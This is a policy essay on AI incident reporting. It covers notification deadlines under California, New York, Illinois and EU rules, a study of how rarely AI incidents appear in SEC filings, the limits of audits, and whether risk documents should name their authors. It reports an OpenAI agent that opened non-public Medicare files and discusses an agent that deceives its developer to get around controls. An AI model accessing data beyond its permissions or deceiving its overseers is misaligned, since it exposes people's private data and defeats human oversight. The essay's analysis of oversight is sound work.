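The laws prescribe no format for the 24-hour warning, and a company can give it to the police, so a phone call would probably be enough. That is sensible when people may be about to die, and a written report can follow. In California and New York, though, the ordinary deadline is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, so a company might argue that its call to the police replaced the written report. The more natural reading is that the company owes both, and officials could settle the point with brief guidance.

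The statutes list only the minimum contents of the mechanism, so officials could probably add fields for who discovered the incident, who judged it reportable and who reported it.

### What the required documents would show

The next table compares five documents that developers or their auditors must produce. Companies may include more than the rules demand.

| Document | Named author | Named approver | Independent reviewer and their access | Recorded disagreement | Version history |
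| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Model Report | Not required | Not required, but the company explains how it decided | Outside evaluators for most new models, with adequate access | Not required | Version number, date and changelog |
| California release summaries | Not required | Not required | Not required, but the company states how far outsiders took part | Not required | Not required |
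| California quarterly summary | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| New York incident report | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Amendments optional |
| Illinois audit report | List of everyone involved in the audit | Lead auditor signs | The auditor sees everything reasonably necessary, unredacted | Departures from the law, with explanations | Not required |

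An official who had the Illinois report would know whom to call at the audit firm but not who at the developer wrote the risk assessment. The "disagreement" in that row covers only the auditor's description of where the developer departed from the law. It would not include the view of an engineer who thought the developer had complied fully but the model was dangerous anyway.

California separately protects staff who assess or manage risk from retaliation if they take serious concerns to the Attorney General or federal authorities. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about their report. These protections are valuable, but using them takes courage, because the employee has to decide that a concern is serious enough to report. It would take less courage to add a line to the assessment itself, such as "one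 reviewer thinks the sample is too small".

### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

The federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary arrangements with frontier developers. In a letter dated 9 September 2026, advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind his executive order of 2 June (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). They described a confidential process that gives the government priority access to AI systems.

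Early access could be better than any signed assurance, because officials could test a model themselves. But while the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check whether developers must name anybody or whether officials keep notes of their calls.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so a signatory does not break the law merely by failing to write or sign a report. But CNA points out that the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that misrepresent the safety of their AI systems. A developer that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it could be doing that.

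### A late notice about Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, opened non-public Medicare files. OpenAI learned of this in August, and Australia received notice on 10 September.

The notice came between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI's discovery, depending on the exact dates. That is longer than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow. It would also miss California's 15-day deadline unless OpenAI made the discovery on or after 26 August.

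None of those deadlines would have helped Australia much. New York's law had not taken effect. Under the state laws, reports go to state officials, who may share them with other parts of government but do not have to tell a foreign country. An agent that opens confidential files without hurting anybody would probably not meet the states' definition of an incident. It would qualify only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches fits this case better, but those reports go to European authorities.

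The deadlines also don't cover the time before discovery. The notice came between 72 and 101 days after the event, and for at least 44 percent of that time OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. A stricter reporting rule can shorten only the time after discovery. To discover incidents sooner, a developer needs to keep logs and have someone read them. The EU Code warns that information leading up to an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company notices, and calls for companies to start keeping track of it beforehand.

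The three dates do not show who at OpenAI recognised the problem, who gave notice, or how they gave it. An Australian official would need all three details to trace the finding to its source. If a government-relations employee gave notice by telephone, the official should ask for the engineer's written account. If the engineer gave notice and attached the logs, the official could start examining them immediately.

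### 307 incidents and four descriptions

Companies that sell shares in the United States already file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and executives personally certify the annual and quarterly ones. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) examines whether AI incidents appear in these filings.

The researchers started from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from media reports. Of its 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026, they could match 307 to one of 21 companies listed in the United States. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

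| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A description of the specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. In 84 of the 278 cases it covered both the type of technology and the type of harm involved, and in the rest it covered only one of the two. An investor might read that self-driving cars carry risks without learning that one of the company's own cars had been in an accident.

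The few incidents that got a substantive mention tended to have large financial or legal consequences. Two had reported impacts of about $304 million at Zillow, the property company, and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business.

The study is careful, but its figures support narrower conclusions than its headline suggests. A company must generally disclose material information, meaning information a reasonable investor would consider important, and many of these incidents probably were not material. Chincholikar and Chawla say explicitly that they are not accusing any company of breaking the law. They also did not search press releases, company websites or investor calls, so they would count a company as silent even if it had described an incident openly on its blog.

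The sample is also skewed, with Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounting for 238 of the 307 incidents. The matching excluded 243 incidents because they involved private companies, so the results cannot show how frontier developers without listed shares behave. Incidents the press never reported are also missing.

A few classifications were debatable. On a second look, the researchers moved one General Motors case from a legal consequence to a specific description, which would make the count five instead of four. They also read every relevant filing for 40 incidents that had appeared to lack substantive disclosure, and found nothing they had missed. That result still allows a miss rate of up to about 7 percent. At the upper limit, they would have overlooked around 21 disclosures across all 300 such incidents, bringing the total to 28, or 9 percent of the sample. Even then, the great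 majority of incidents could not be identified from the filings.

The severity results are much weaker. Companies made a substantive disclosure for two of 42 severe incidents and four of 215 limited ones. With so few cases, the study had less than a one in four chance of detecting even a threefold difference, so it can't tell us whether companies disclose severe incidents more often.

The lesson for designing safety reports is that a signature covers only what the form requires. The executives could honestly certify these filings without mentioning an incident they considered immaterial. Even the SEC's rule requiring disclosure of cybersecurity incidents within four business days applies only once the company has determined that the incident is material.

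In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose that the SEC define material AI incidents. Their examples include systematic model failures, major outages and errors that require remedies for many customers. Such guidance would leave companies less discretion over what to disclose. It would still be aimed at investors, so it could easily miss a dangerous weakness that had not yet cost the company money.

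### What an outside auditor could check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the most detailed audit requirement of the four texts. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has some incentive to report favorably.

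The auditor must describe its methods and the information it reviewed, list its staff and their conflicts of interest, and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. QinetiQ would have had to either lie on such a form or disclose that it had read none of BAE's reports.

However, the audit checks only whether the developer complied with the law's requirements on frameworks, reports and accurate statements. If a developer promises in its framework to test each model for dangerous biological knowledge, and does so with an easy test, an auditor could find that it complied without asking whether a harder test would have given a different answer.

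The EU's outside evaluators are better placed to ask because they test the model itself. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access. Depending on the risk, they may need the model's internal activations, its written reasoning, or a version with few safeguards. Their tests reveal less about whether the company follows its own procedures, so a developer could benefit from having both an evaluator and an auditor.

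Illinois lets developers impose security rules on auditors, including limits on taking notes, copying material and removing it from the building. Protecting model weights from theft is a good reason for strict rules, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding a year later, much as FDA officials struggled to reconstruct their calls with Biogen. A safer compromise would be to let auditors take full notes and leave them in a sealed file at the developer's office.

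The auditor gives the report to the developer, which sends a redacted copy to the state. The developer must explain its redactions and keep the full version, but the statute guarantees officials only the redacted one. The auditor could instead send the full report directly to the state, and the developer could redact the public copy. The EU Code already allows something like this on a small scale, since a developer may arrange for outside evaluators to tell the AI Office directly what access they had.

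An auditor could also test the review trail by picking conclusions at random from a published risk summary and asking the developer for each one's author, test data, reviewer's comments and approval. If one conclusion in ten had no traceable author, a sample of ten would include at least one such conclusion about 65 percent of the time, and a sample of 30 about 96 percent of the time. This would cost far less than repeating the tests, and it would give staff a reason to keep the trail up to date.

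### Should developers name their staff?

The main argument for names is that they help officials trace errors, as the audit-partner studies suggest. Names can also protect authors, because an analyst whose warning is missing from the final version could more easily prove she gave it.

Some AI documents already carry names. The EU Code, for example, lists its nine chairs and vice-chairs on the title page. But declaring a particular model safe exposes a person more than writing a code does. If the model later helped somebody carry out an attack, strangers could find the analyst named on the document within minutes and threaten her. She might be a junior employee who had objected to the release, but her name alone would not show that.

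Lawyers would also read the list. The fines in the state laws are for companies, and New York's law does not let private citizens sue over violations. But prosecutors can still charge individuals under ordinary fraud laws, as they did with Mark Forkner, who was acquitted. People suing on other grounds would also want to question whoever signed. Employers could reduce the risk to staff by promising to pay the legal costs of those who acted in good faith.

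An engineer who expects the public to read her name beside a risk estimate may be less candid on paper, writing defensively or raising her doubts only by phone. A rule meant to improve the written record would then keep the most useful comments out of it.

Developers could reduce these drawbacks by giving names only to the regulator. California, New York and Illinois already have confidential channels for summaries of internal-use risks. They restrict which officials may read the summaries and exempt them from public-records laws. A developer could attach a page to its summary that names the author, reviewer and approver of each main conclusion and notes whether anyone still disagreed. Listing people by conclusion is better than putting 200 contributors on the cover, which would recreate the problem of many hands.

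Confidentiality would offer imperfect protection. California's officials may forward incident reports to legislators and the federal government, and an exemption from public-records requests does not by itself prevent a court from ordering disclosure. Some employees may also fear the government more than the public, particularly when it is in a dispute with their employer, as it was with Anthropic during the Fable 5 suspension. Confidentiality would also keep outsiders from noticing when the same reviewer had approved several faulty assessments.

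Codes could replace names for many purposes. If a developer gave each analyst a permanent number and used it in every report, a regulator could find all of analyst 47's work without learning who that was. The developer would keep the key and reveal a name when an official had a specific reason to ask. In a small team, only colleagues might be able to guess who a number belonged to. The entry should also show where software did part of the work. Chincholikar and Chawla, for example, reported that an Anthropic model had helped with code and minor editing in their study, while they did the classification and interpretation themselves.

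The case for privacy is much weaker for approvers. Senior executives are already public figures, earn much more than analysts, and have the power to stop a release. A reasonable rule would be to publish the approver's name with a statement of what they read, and give authors' and reviewers' names only to the regulator. The approver could not then blame an anonymous team, and an analyst could record an unwelcome result without having to defend it in public.
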